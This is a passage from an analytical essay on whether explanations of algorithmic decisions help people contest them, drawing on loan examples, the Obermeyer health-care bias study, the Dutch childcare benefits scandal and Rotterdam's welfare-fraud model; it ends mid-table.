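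A general description of how the AI worked reduced people's intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of the recommendation did. Such a description may give people reason to think the system is usually reliable, but it can't show a person whether the court made a mistake in her own case. The researchers found that explanations increased trust mainly because people felt the process was fair and, above all, that the court respected them. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust.

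Whether fewer appeals are good depends on which appeals people drop. Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings, of which 100 are wrong, and half the people appeal when they get no explanation. The court then tries one kind of explanation that reassures everybody equally and another that helps people see whether the ruling was wrong.

| Explanation | Appeals against the 900 correct rulings | Appeals against the 100 wrong rulings | Total appeals | Wrong rulings that nobody appeals |
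|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| Reassures everybody | 360 | 40 | 400 | 60 |
| Reveals mistakes | 320 | 80 | 400 | 20 |

Both kinds of explanation reduce the number of appeals by 100. The reassuring one prevents 90 pointless appeals but also deters 10 people who should have appealed. The other prevents 130 pointless appeals and leads 30 more people to challenge a wrong ruling. The Dublin figures are averages for an imagined ruling, so they cannot show which kind the researchers' explanation resembled.

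Even an explanation that only reassures has some value when the ruling is correct. Losing a case is easier to bear for someone who feels that the court treated her fairly, and she saves time and money if she decides against an appeal she was bound to lose. Respect may also require giving people reasons, even when the reasons change nothing, though a false explanation could make someone feel just as respected as a true one.

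The organisation that writes the explanation often benefits when people do not appeal. Martens and colleagues warn that companies may give just enough information to discourage further questions, or choose a convenient explanation from several true ones. In their example, a bank tells a woman that it would have approved her loan if she had earned more than $3,000, been in her job ten years longer and asked for $100,000 less. The bank deliberately does not tell her that it would also have approved the loan if she had been a man. She might well find the explanation clear and respectful, and decide not to complain.

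Researchers could test whether an explanation prevents pointless appeals or justified ones by giving people decisions with known mistakes, much as Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians models with known biases. A good explanation would make people more likely to appeal those decisions, even if their trust in the court fell.

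## Using an explanation to contest a decision

Suppose Ruth's letter says that she would have got the loan with a guarantor. If she has none, she can accept the decision, look for a guarantor and apply again, which is recourse. But if her brother signed as guarantor last month and the lender failed to record it, she can tell from the letter that the refusal was wrong when the lender made it, and she can contest it.

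In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) object that explanations meant only for recourse shift responsibility for bad outcomes from the people who design a system to the people it affects. A loan applicant busy improving her score may never ask whether the lender should be scoring people that way. They add that Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations, conceded that contesting a decision probably requires some understanding of the logic behind it.

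### When the other side writes the explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. The developer of a skin cancer detection tool and the doctors who use it want much the same thing from an explanation. A lender that has refused a loan would rather not reverse its decision, and it writes the explanation knowing that the applicant may use it in a complaint.

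The lender can choose among many defensible explanations without lying, because it selects the model, the explanation method, the settings and the reference population. Bordt and colleagues tested this on a standard dataset that describes German loan applicants by 20 features. With a common type of black-box model, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. For a typical applicant about whom two models agreed, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other. People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, and the recipient may have no way to tell.

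A regulator could check whether the lender's explanations fit its model only by running the model on cases she chooses. Bordt and colleagues argue that she would then no longer need the explanations, since she could test directly whether the model treats men and women differently. That goes a little too far, because an explanation can still suggest what to test. Direct testing also doesn't help Ruth, who cannot run the model and may have only the letter.

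She could compare her letter with other people's. Nicholson Price, reviewing work by Babic and Cohen for the legal journal Jotwell, notes that people who share their explanations may soon find that the system seems to have applied different rules to them. But two local explanations can differ and both be true, so a difference would justify asking questions but wouldn't prove a mistake.

### Noticing that something looks wrong

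Selbst and Barocas describe how an explanation can expose an error. People learn from it what the model does, then use their own knowledge to judge whether that makes sense. Doctors rejected the asthma rule in this way. In another case, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a model that distinguished photos of wolves from photos of huskies, and found that it relied on snow in the background. People know that snow is not part of a wolf, and can guess that wolves are photographed in snow more often than huskies are.

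Such stories are easy to make up. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been in the snow until they looked it up. They concluded that the story would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped.

Many patterns are neither plainly right nor plainly wrong. One study found that employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. Such people may make careful choices, or the link may be a coincidence. An applicant rejected for using the preinstalled browser would find the reason absurd, but the pattern could still be real. Computer scientists tend to keep a pattern unless it is obviously faulty. Some legal scholars would instead forbid a pattern that nobody can make sense of if it disadvantages a protected group. Selbst and Barocas point out that neither rule shows whether a strange pattern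 is sound, and that machine learning is most valuable for finding patterns nobody expected. They want developers to document why they built a model as they did, so that reviewers don't have to rely on intuition alone.

### Two ways for a decision to be correct

How much can a conflict between an explanation and someone's intuition prove? Freiesleben and colleagues answer this with two standards of correctness. A decision is normatively correct if it matches the fact that matters to the lender. The lender should have approved Ruth if she would have repaid. Nobody can know that in advance, so the lender works with probabilities and accepts some mistakes. A decision is epistemically correct if it follows from the true probability, which means that the lender should

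approve if p(x) > τ

where x is the applicant's true data, p(x) is the share of people with those data who repay, and τ is the lender's cutoff. The actual decision uses the model's estimate instead of p and the data on file instead of x, and either can be wrong.

Suppose the cutoff for a loan is an 80% chance of repayment, and 75% of people with Ruth's data repay. Refusing her is epistemically correct, but normatively wrong if she would have repaid. If instead 85% of such people repay but the model estimates 70%, the refusal is epistemically wrong whether or not she would have repaid.

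Both standards come from the lender's own aims, so Ruth can use them without persuading the lender to adopt new principles. But she can't use them to challenge those aims, for example by arguing that the cutoff is too strict.

### Why an error nearby is not enough

Freiesleben and colleagues proved what follows when an explanation conflicts with an intuition, assuming the intuition is correct. The result for LIME also requires the surrogate to fit the model closely enough, and the result for anchors requires the anchor to overlap enough with the cases the intuition covers.

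| Intuition | Conflicting explanation | What the conflict proves |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar people should get the same decision | A counterfactual that differs only slightly from the applicant | A wrong decision about the applicant or someone similar |
| More of a favourable feature should not lower the estimate | A LIME score with the wrong sign | A wrong probability for someone similar |
| Certain facts are reason enough to approve | An anchor that leads to refusal despite those facts | A wrong decision about the applicant or someone similar |

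They illustrated the first conflict with a decision tree that they let grow until it overfitted the German loan data. The tree refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. If such similar applications deserve the same decision, the tree was wrong about one, but the counterfactual does not show which. The following numbers, adapted from one of the paper's counterexamples, use a cutoff of 50%.

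| | True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 20% | 40% | refused | refuse |
| Similar person | 26% | 52% | approved | refuse |

Suppose a lender's model correctly refuses one applicant but approves another by mistake. If the refused applicant complained that the two should get the same decision, the lender could agree and refuse them both.

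A LIME score with the wrong sign proves even less. Suppose that as income rises, people's true chance of repaying goes up from 55% to 65%, while the model's estimate falls from 90% to 70%. The model has the direction wrong, but with a cutoff of 50% it still makes the correct decision for everyone in that range.

Intuitions can also be mistaken. A 17-year-old and an 18-year-old may have almost identical applications, yet only the 18-year-old can legally take out a loan. Very high earners may have unstable incomes.

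Almost every model makes some mistakes, so an error in a similar case is only weak evidence that a particular refusal was wrong. It could still justify a closer look, and Freiesleben and colleagues accept it as a starting point. They set aside ethical grounds for a complaint. If an explanation shows that a woman would have got the loan had she been a man, she may have a discrimination claim even if the model correctly estimated her chance of repaying.

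### Evidence that could reverse Ruth's refusal

Ruth would have a stronger case if other, equally good models disagreed about her. Suppose the lender repeats its procedure for building a model 100 times, varying only choices that it has no good reason to settle one way, and 35 of the models approve her while 65 refuse. If she deserves approval, 65 models are wrong, and if she deserves refusal, 35 are wrong. At least 35% are wrong either way. Unless the lender has some reason to trust its own model more than the others,

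chance that the model is wrong about her ≥ the smaller of (share that approve, share that refuse)

This bound would be a good reason to have a person review her application, but it does not show that the refusal was wrong, since most of the models still refuse her. Even if all 100 models agreed, the refusal could still be wrong, because they could have learned the same mistake from the same data. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to draw the models at random and without regard to the applicant, since a lender could otherwise pick models that agree.

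Ruth has a simpler argument if the lender's data are wrong. If she had a guarantor but her file lists none, her corrected score is 65 and the lender should approve her. To deny this, the lender would have to question its own model. The argument works only if correcting the error would change the decision. An applicant with no steady job and high debts could prove the same mistake, but her score would rise only from 20 to 35, which is still too low for approval.

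People often cannot see such errors, because lenders also collect data from other sources, including court records that may belong to someone with the same name. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see the data the model uses about them and run the model on corrected values.

Ruth might also have relevant evidence that the model cannot use, such as proof that she will inherit enough next month to pay off her debts. The estimate may be right for people who share her three recorded facts but wrong for her. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that people should judge on all the available evidence. They offer a proof that, for a decision-maker with perfect probabilities, considering extra evidence does not increase the average number of normatively wrong decisions.

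That is true when the cutoff is 50%, but with a stricter cutoff the number of mistakes can rise. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment, and 85 of the 100 people in a group would repay. It approves them all and makes 15 mistakes. New evidence then splits the group into halves with repayment chances of 95% and 75%. The lender now refuses the second half and makes 40 mistakes on average, nearly all of them refusals of people who would have repaid. It may still be better off, because an 80% cutoff suits a lender that loses four times as much from a default as from turning away a good customer. The lender's expected losses cannot rise when it uses better evidence well, but applicants as a group may do worse.

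The lender also has no model that estimates how much an inheritance improves Ruth's chances, so she would have to persuade a person. Freiesleben and colleagues expect most disputes to end in this kind of negotiation. They say the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all three kinds of evidence when a decision is fully automated. But their account works best when the lender wants to find out who will repay. They acknowledge that where interests conflict, as Bordt and colleagues expect, it is unclear who should supply the evidence and who should mediate.

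### An applicant who changed her date of birth

An American job applicant over 55 applied to iTutorGroup, which hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The company's software rejected her immediately. According to HR Dive, a trade news site, she tested the system by applying again about a day later with the same information except for a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview.

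She complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination. In 2022 the agency sued, alleging that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that more than 200 people had been rejected this way. The company denied the allegations but settled in 2023 for $365,000. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, the company had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States, and if it starts again, the settlement bars it from asking applicants' dates of birth before a job offer.

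The applicant did not need an explanation, because her two applications differed only in date of birth. But the alleged rule was unusually easy to find. The law firm Seyfarth points out that although news reports called this an AI case, the complaint alleged only an automatic age cutoff. If age had been one of many inputs and had a small effect, changing her date of birth might have changed her score without getting her an interview. Someone who tested a lender by putting false information in a loan application could also be accused of fraud.

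### A defendant who could not test his score

Eric Loomis challenged a Wisconsin court's use of his COMPAS score in sentencing him. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court ruled against him. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records used to calculate the score, and it allowed judges to consider such scores as long as they did not determine the sentence. But the company that made COMPAS kept the weights secret, so Loomis could not find out how the tool had combined that information. Stewart (2026) adds in *Beyond Explanation* that he also could not compare his treatment with that of similar defendants.

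In the Columbia Law Review, Deeks (2019) argued that judges have their own reasons to demand explanations of sentencing algorithms, because they must justify their sentences and want to avoid reversal on appeal. The *Loomis* ruling weakens that incentive, because it lets a judge who has other grounds for a sentence consider an algorithm's risk score without being able to explain it.

### What happened in 168 cases

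Stewart, an independent researcher, collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, including these two. The cases covered employment, housing, credit and insurance, health care, criminal justice, government benefits and online platforms. He counted a case as a success if it led to a judgment or injunction for the challengers, a regulator's finding against the organisation, or a settlement of at least $50,000. Forty-eight cases were still unresolved.

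| Challengers' access to evidence about the system | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| Full or partial | 101 | 8 | 93% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

The six failures with full access were all suits against online platforms. Stewart attributes them to platforms' legal immunity in the United States, which can block a claim however strong the evidence is.

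Challengers with access to evidence won 92% to 94% of the time, whether the organisation gave them a detailed explanation, a vague one or none. The four challengers who had detailed explanations but no access to evidence all lost.

Stewart himself says these figures do not show that access to evidence causes success. Strong cases may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and defendants often settle when the evidence looks damaging. Suppose 100 people suspect discrimination and 20 of them are right. If all 100 get access to evidence and only those 20 sue, nearly every case with access will succeed, but access will not have helped the other 80 win anything.

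Stewart's method adds to the uncertainty. He classified every case himself. When he reclassified 50 of them two weeks later, he reached the same view on access in 47, but another researcher might have disagreed with him more often. When access was borderline, he counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and such people probably had stronger cases to begin with. He lists iTutorGroup as a case with full access, although the court docket at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse shows that the parties settled before the planned exchange of evidence about rejected applicants. He also counts 11 resolved cases without access in one table and 13 in another. With so few cases, reclassifying a handful could change the 9% considerably.

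Stewart argues for a right to evidence on the grounds that a challenge should fail because the evidence does not support it, not because the person could not obtain any. His argument does not depend on how many more people would win their challenges.

### Five ways a challenge can fail

Stewart lists five obstacles, any of which can stop a complaint.

| Obstacle | How it could affect Ruth |
|---|---|
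| No explanation | The lender refuses her without giving a reason |
| An explanation without evidence | The letter blames her debts, but she cannot check the figure or test a different one |
| Evidence without a forum | She can prove that the figure is wrong, but nobody will hear her complaint |
| A forum without standards | A manager hears her complaint and can dismiss it for any reason |
| Standards without a remedy | The manager admits the mistake, but nobody corrects the file |

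He thinks research and regulation concentrate on the first obstacle, and proposes a right to test the system as a remedy for the second. After an unfavourable decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system. She could submit up to 50 altered applications and see their scores, but not the model's parameters or training data. The organisation would have to use the version of the model that made the original decision. If it had not kept that version, the reviewer would presume in her favour.

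Here the applicant chooses which change to test, whereas the organisation chooses which change to mention in a counterfactual explanation. The woman whose bank did not tell her that it would have approved a man could test this herself.

In Stewart's example, a hiring system gives a 58-year-old engineer named Maria a score of 0.42, below the cutoff of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, though the result would not automatically get her the job. Stewart would allow an appeal if a change that should not matter reversed the outcome or moved the applicant by more than 15 percentile points. He offers these thresholds as illustrations for regulators to adjust.

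Such tests can mislead because they can create unrealistic inputs. Maria's application also mentions 25 years of experience, which few people who graduated in 2011 could have by now, so part of the change in her score could be arbitrary. The employer might also say that a recent degree is relevant to the job. The test cannot establish whether the graduation date should matter, so a reviewer would have to decide.

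### Cost, gaming and secrecy

Stewart expects the cost to be modest because few people would use the right. American consumers dispute about 8 million credit records a year, a rate he puts at 4%, and each dispute costs $5 to $10 to handle. This comparison may be too optimistic, because correcting a record is simpler than keeping old models running and justifying differences between scores. Applicants would also need time and skill to run tests. Stewart proposes automatic tests for common kinds of discrimination, reports in plain language and publicly funded help, but concedes that many people might still need a professional.

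Applicants could also use the tests to learn how to get a better score without becoming better borrowers. Stewart replies that 50 queries cover less than 1% of the possibilities in a typical system, and that investigators have sent matched pairs of applicants to landlords since 1968 without widespread gaming. But those investigators were looking for discrimination and were not trying to get a loan. For fraud detection, where people have an obvious reason to evade the system, he would let only licensed representatives run the tests. Organisations might cheat too, so he wants regulators to make unannounced checks.

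Withholding a model's parameters does not always keep the model secret. Ruth's lender uses three yes-or-no facts, so eight queries would reveal the score of every possible applicant. The same number of queries would reveal far less about a model with hundreds of features. A right to run tests could therefore give lenders who care about secrecy a reason to avoid the simple models that Rudin recommends, unless the law required them to publish such models anyway.

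## What an explanation of the model leaves out

Suppose Ruth's file is correct, the lender applied its formula properly, and the letter describes the formula faithfully. She could still reasonably object to the formula itself. People at the lender chose what it should predict, which records to fit it to and where to put the cutoff, and an explanation of the model takes those choices as given.

| Choice | At Ruth's lender | How another choice could matter |
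|---|---|---|
| What the score predicts | Whether someone will repay | A score for expected profit might favour people who pay late and owe fees |
| Whose records developers use | The lender's past borrowers | Few of them may resemble Ruth |
| Where the cutoff lies | 60 points | With a cutoff of 50, Ruth would have got the loan |
| Whom the lender assesses | Everyone who applies | The lender could approve long-standing customers without a score |
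| How staff use the score | They refuse anyone below the cutoff | A loan officer could look at payslips first |
| What happens afterwards | Ruth borrows elsewhere at a higher rate | The higher payments could themselves cause her to default |

Post-hoc methods vary the applicant's data and hold everything in this table fixed. Counterfactual software, for example, never searches for a change to the cutoff.

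### Predicting cost instead of need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used tools.

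The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race, to predict how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year. The programme was for people with complex health needs, and cost seemed a reasonable stand-in for those needs because sicker people generally need and receive more care. The programme also aimed to save money.

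Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. They scored no higher because hospitals and insurers spent less on them. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients. All the patients had insurance, but some may have lacked transport or time off work, distrusted doctors, or met with discrimination.

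The scores predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) points out that the model would have passed a conventional validity check, because the fault was in using cost as a measure of need.

### What a feature attribution would have shown

A small invented model shows what the patients might have learned from an explanation. Suppose that

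predicted cost = $1,000 + 0.5 × last year's cost + $1,200 × number of chronic conditions

and that the programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000. Ann and Beth each have four chronic conditions. Ann's care cost $9,000 last year. Beth's cost $7,200, because she has no car and sees specialists less often. The model predicts $10,300 for Ann and $9,400 for Beth, so only Ann gets a place.

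If Ann is the reference, SHAP assigns −$900 to Beth's lower costs and 0 to her chronic conditions. From a counterfactual explanation, Beth would learn that she would have got a place if her care had cost $1,200 more. Both explanations are perfectly faithful. The model is transparent, and its forecast for Beth may well be right, since she will probably still have no car next year. But she would not learn from any of this that the programme has mistaken her difficulty in getting care for a sign that she needs less of it.

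In *Beyond Model Interpretability*, Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) likewise expect that an explanation of the real algorithm would have highlighted costs without exposing the racial bias. Race was not an input, so an ordinary attribution could not have given it a score.

### Comparing scores with health

Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias without explaining any individual score. They linked the scores to diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings, and checked whether

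average health of Black patients with score R = average health of white patients with score R

The two groups were clearly unequal in health but nearly equal in cost. To make these comparisons, the researchers needed scores and medical records for thousands of people, which a patient contesting her own score would not have. They also knew what the model had learned to predict, so they could work out why the two results differed.

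They then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' recorded health, which a real model would have to predict, so changing the model might achieve less.

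To see how much less, the researchers trained three models the same way but had each predict a different outcome, which computer scientists call the label. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black patients in this group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
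| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while the models were fairly similar on the other measures. Someone still had to decide which label came closest to need. A count of conditions is also a stand-in for need, since one person's diabetes can be much worse than another's.

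The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same inputs and training process. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a test to catch such faults earlier by comparing possible labels using records from only 1,024 patients.

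Doctors corrected little of the bias, although they received information from patients' records as well as the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. Choosing the people predicted to have the most chronic conditions at each score would have raised it to 26.9%.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

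In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, much of the harm came from what officials did after they suspected a family. The tax administration paid parents a benefit in advance and checked later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a risk model to select applications for officials to review. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and called this discriminatory.

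Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and those who could not prove they had paid their full share could lose the whole year's benefit. A family might have to repay €10,000 because it could not account for a few hundred euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

Officials made matters worse. When they suspected a childcare agency of fraud, they sometimes stopped payments to all the parents who used it, without examining each family's case. They often failed to tell parents which documents were missing. If they decided that a parent had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, they refused that parent a normal repayment plan.

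*Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of families faced unjustified accusations of fraud, and that many fell into poverty or deeper into it. The government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry.

A faithful feature attribution could have shown a parent whom the model had selected that it used nationality, which would have been valuable evidence of discrimination. But it would not have covered the repayment rule or the missing documents. A parent who lost her benefit because officials suspected her childcare agency might not have had a high risk score, so even a perfect explanation of her score could have been irrelevant to what happened to her.

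Removing nationality from the model would have changed who was reviewed, but anyone under review who failed to produce a receipt would still have faced the same bill.

### Five hazards in Rotterdam

Buszydlik and colleagues looked more closely at another Dutch model, which the city of Rotterdam used to decide which people on long-term social assistance to re-examine. The model used 315 features. Journalists found that it was biased against groups such as migrants and single mothers. The model prompted 22% of the city's fraud investigations in 2019, and the city stopped using it in 2021.

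The researchers identified five ways the system could cause harm and asked whether explanations could prevent them. They assumed the explanations would be faithful and meaningful.

| Hazard | Could explanations help? |
|---|---|
| The data are poor or unsuitable | Not enough, because people must judge which features are legitimate |
| Staff cannot interpret the scores or correct them | Yes |
| People do not know that a model selected them | No, because the city must tell them first |
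| People find it hard to complain | Yes, in part |
| The model keeps selecting people whom officials have already cleared | No, because the city must change how it selects people |

A simple model would not have removed the other three hazards either. The researchers add that most benefit recipients could not have followed even the simplest model with 315 features.

The researchers worked from public documents and reasoned about what could go wrong, so the table does not show how often each problem occurred. Their verdict on data quality may be a little harsh. Age was the model's most important feature, and an official who learned this might have asked whether it was a legitimate reason to investigate someone. The researchers accept that explanations can encourage such reflection, but the explanations available in practice were far from ideal. One program for finding counterfactuals suggested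 changing up to 70 features for one person.

### When decisions change the data

A model's decisions can affect the records that developers use to train the next model. This is called feedback, and an explanation of either model can miss it.

Suppose a city has two districts with 1,000 benefit recipients each, and 10% of recipients in each district have made a reporting error. Officials check 300 people in the north and 100 in the south, so they record 30 errors in the north and 10 in the south. If developers assume that nobody else made an error, their model estimates an error rate of 3% for the north and 1% for the south. The city therefore carries out its next 400 checks entirely in the north and records 40 more errors. The files now contain 70 errors from the north and 10 from the south, and a model trained on them would rate northerners as seven times as risky as southerners.

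A faithful explanation of a northern resident's score would name her district, and the city's records would seem to support it. The developers could avoid this mistake by using only records of people whom officials had checked, since the error rate among them is 10% in both districts. But that works only if officials chose people the same way in both districts. If they followed up tips in the north and picked people at random in the south, the rates would still not be comparable.

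In Rotterdam, officials had used their own judgement to select people for earlier investigations, and the model learned from the results. Buszydlik and colleagues think this is probably why it was biased. The city retrained the model periodically, and officials investigated some people more than once while it was in use. If someone's circumstances stay much the same, her score will too, and the model can select her again even after officials found nothing wrong. The researchers do not measure how much retraining increased the bias.

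A lender sees whether people repay only if it gives them loans. If its model wrongly refuses everyone like Ruth, the next set of training data will contain nobody like her who repaid, which can hide the mistake.

### Seeing inside and looking around

In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity. Companies and governments may keep an algorithm secret, people may lack the technical knowledge to understand it, or the algorithm may be too large and too unlike human reasoning for anyone to follow. Post-hoc explanations mainly address the last two.

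Secrecy had made tools like the health-care algorithm hard for outsiders to study. But developers knew that they were predicting costs, and a Society of Actuaries review had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they did it. This crucial fact was not hidden from the industry by any of Burrell's three sources of opacity. In the Dutch scandal, secrecy about the model was only part of the problem, because parents also could not find out what officials wanted from them.

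Ananny and Crawford (2016) argue in *Seeing without knowing* that people can see inside a system without understanding it or being able to govern it. Even engineers with full access to Google's image recognition software could not say exactly why it had labelled Black people as gorillas. Systems also change, so what people learn about one version may not hold for the next. In Rotterdam, journalists obtained the code, the model and the training data, but published their investigation two years after the city stopped using the model.

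Disclosure also achieves little unless someone, such as a court, has the power to act on it. Buszydlik and colleagues mention SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting possible welfare fraud, which a court in The Hague banned because it violated the right to private life. The ruling stopped the whole system, which no explanation of a single score could have done.

Ananny and Crawford want people to look across a system, at the relations between its code, data, staff and institutions. This advice suits the Dutch scandal, where the worst decisions lay outside the model, better than the health-care case, where one aspect of how developers trained the model accounted for most of the bias. It also leaves open how far an investigator should look, since almost anything in society could affect a benefit claim.

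A more practical way to decide is to use the three frames that Selbst and colleagues distinguish. The algorithmic frame is the narrowest and contains only the relation between a model's inputs and outputs. The data frame also includes the choice of inputs and labels, and the sociotechnical frame adds the people and institutions that act on the results. Post-hoc explanations cover only the algorithmic frame. Researchers had to use the data frame to find the fault in the health-care algorithm, and the Dutch repayment rule appears only in the sociotechnical frame.

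Selbst and colleagues, writing about fairness, named five traps for designers who draw the boundary too narrowly, and all five apply to the cases here. UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems* turns the traps into questions for developers.

| Trap | The mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out part of the system that determines the outcome | Examining the Dutch risk model but not the repayment rule |
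| Portability | Moving a tool to a setting that it does not suit | Using a cost forecast, which is good for planning a budget, to find the sickest patients |
| Formalism | Treating a mathematical test as the full meaning of fairness | Calling the health-care scores fair because they predict costs equally well for both groups |
| Ripple effect | Ignoring how a tool changes the system around it | Retraining a model on investigations that it prompted |
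| Solutionism | Overlooking solutions that need no technology | Adjusting Rotterdam's model when the city could simply limit repeat investigations |

### Explanations that include society

Smart and Kasirzadeh propose socio-structural explanations, which explain a model's output partly through the institutions, rules and inequalities around the model. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, an instructor decides in advance to give exactly one A. Mary gets it, and someone explains that she wrote an original and thoughtful exam. That is true but incomplete, because several students could have written thoughtful exams and only one could have got an A. A full explanation has to mention the grading rule and how Mary did compared with the others.

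The hospital's cutoff works the same way. Because it is a percentile, a patient can drop below it when other people's predicted costs rise, even if her own score stays the same. An explanation of her score could not show why she lost her place.

Smart and Kasirzadeh attribute the health-care algorithm's behaviour to its developers' use of cost as a measure of need in a country where Black patients have long had worse access to care. Such an explanation suggests different remedies. In their invented example of a hiring model that penalises career gaps, an auditor who knows that women more often interrupt their careers to care for children could limit the penalty, or require a person to review anyone who ranks lower mainly because of a gap.

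Researchers can test some parts of a socio-structural explanation more easily than others. Obermeyer and colleagues measured the spending gap and showed that the bias shrank when they changed the label. They did not measure how much of the gap came from poverty, distrust or discrimination, and relied on earlier research for possible causes. They cite a randomised trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care from Black doctors. The trial supports the idea that relations between doctors and patients matter, but cannot show how much those relations contributed to the $1,801 gap.

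Smart and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that these explanations require sociological expertise and are not always useful. A hospital could also misuse them by blaming its scores on centuries of inequality instead of admitting that its supplier could fix most of the problem by changing one label.

### Who is able to object

Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, say that anyone who calls a system explainable should ask "explainable to whom?" Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, go further and argue that holding an algorithm accountable requires a critical audience, meaning people willing and able to question it. On this view, transparency depends on who looks at a model and what they can do with what they see, so a company needs to do more than publish a model to make it transparent.

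The developers of the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions, published its code so that anyone could examine it, but noticed that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that people had become less inclined to challenge the results, apparently because openness made the model seem trustworthy. This was their impression, and nobody tested whether people would have challenged a secret version more.

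Experts can also share the assumptions they ought to question. The US Congressional Budget Office reviewed Pensim2, the British government's pension simulation model. The Office used the same type of model, so it understood the technique but was unlikely to doubt its suitability. The same may have happened with health-care algorithms, since a reviewer who judges them by how well they predict costs will not discover that cost is the wrong target. Even a developer who worked on Pensim2 did not know where some of its numbers came from.

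Obermeyer and colleagues were a suitable audience for the health-care algorithm because they understood both statistics and medicine, had the patients' records, and did not depend on the manufacturer. The manufacturer was also willing to check their results. Rotterdam's critical audience was mainly the city's own auditors and, later, journalists. The journalists contacted dozens of cities, but only Rotterdam agreed to share its code. The most open city therefore received the most detailed criticism, which gives other cities a reason to stay silent unless the law requires them to disclose as much.

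### Starting from the model

An explanation of the model can be a good starting point for an inquiry into the wider system. If Beth learns that she missed a place because her care cost too little, she may well ask why cost matters for getting into a programme for sick people. A Dutch parent who saw her nationality in a list of reasons would have known what to ask the tax administration. The explanation doesn't answer these questions, but people might never have asked them without it.

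An explanation works less well when the features look harmless. Suppose the developers of the health-care algorithm had used procedures and medications instead of past costs. People who had trouble seeing a specialist would have had fewer procedures, so they could still have received lower scores. But a doctor who saw "few recent procedures" in an explanation would probably have found it medically sensible and looked no further.

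A hospital could make the inquiry easier by telling patients what the score estimates, which no attribution method supplies. If the hospital told Beth in her letter that the score estimated the cost of her care, she could object that cost is a poor measure of how ill she is, whichever features the model had used.

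## Decisions made by several organisations and models

Beth's hospital can tell her what her score estimates only if it knows this itself, and it bought the software from another company. That company may depend on other companies' data and models. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) call such networks AI supply chains and report that the organisations in them often document little about whom they depend on.

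### A job application and the companies behind it

Suppose Leila applies for an accounting job at a logistics firm. The firm bought its recruitment software from a vendor. The software contains a ranking model, which another company trained on past applications from a data supplier, and a language model that summarises each application. A recruiter at the firm reads the summaries and decides whom to interview.

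| Participant | What they know | What they keep on file | Do they owe Leila an explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
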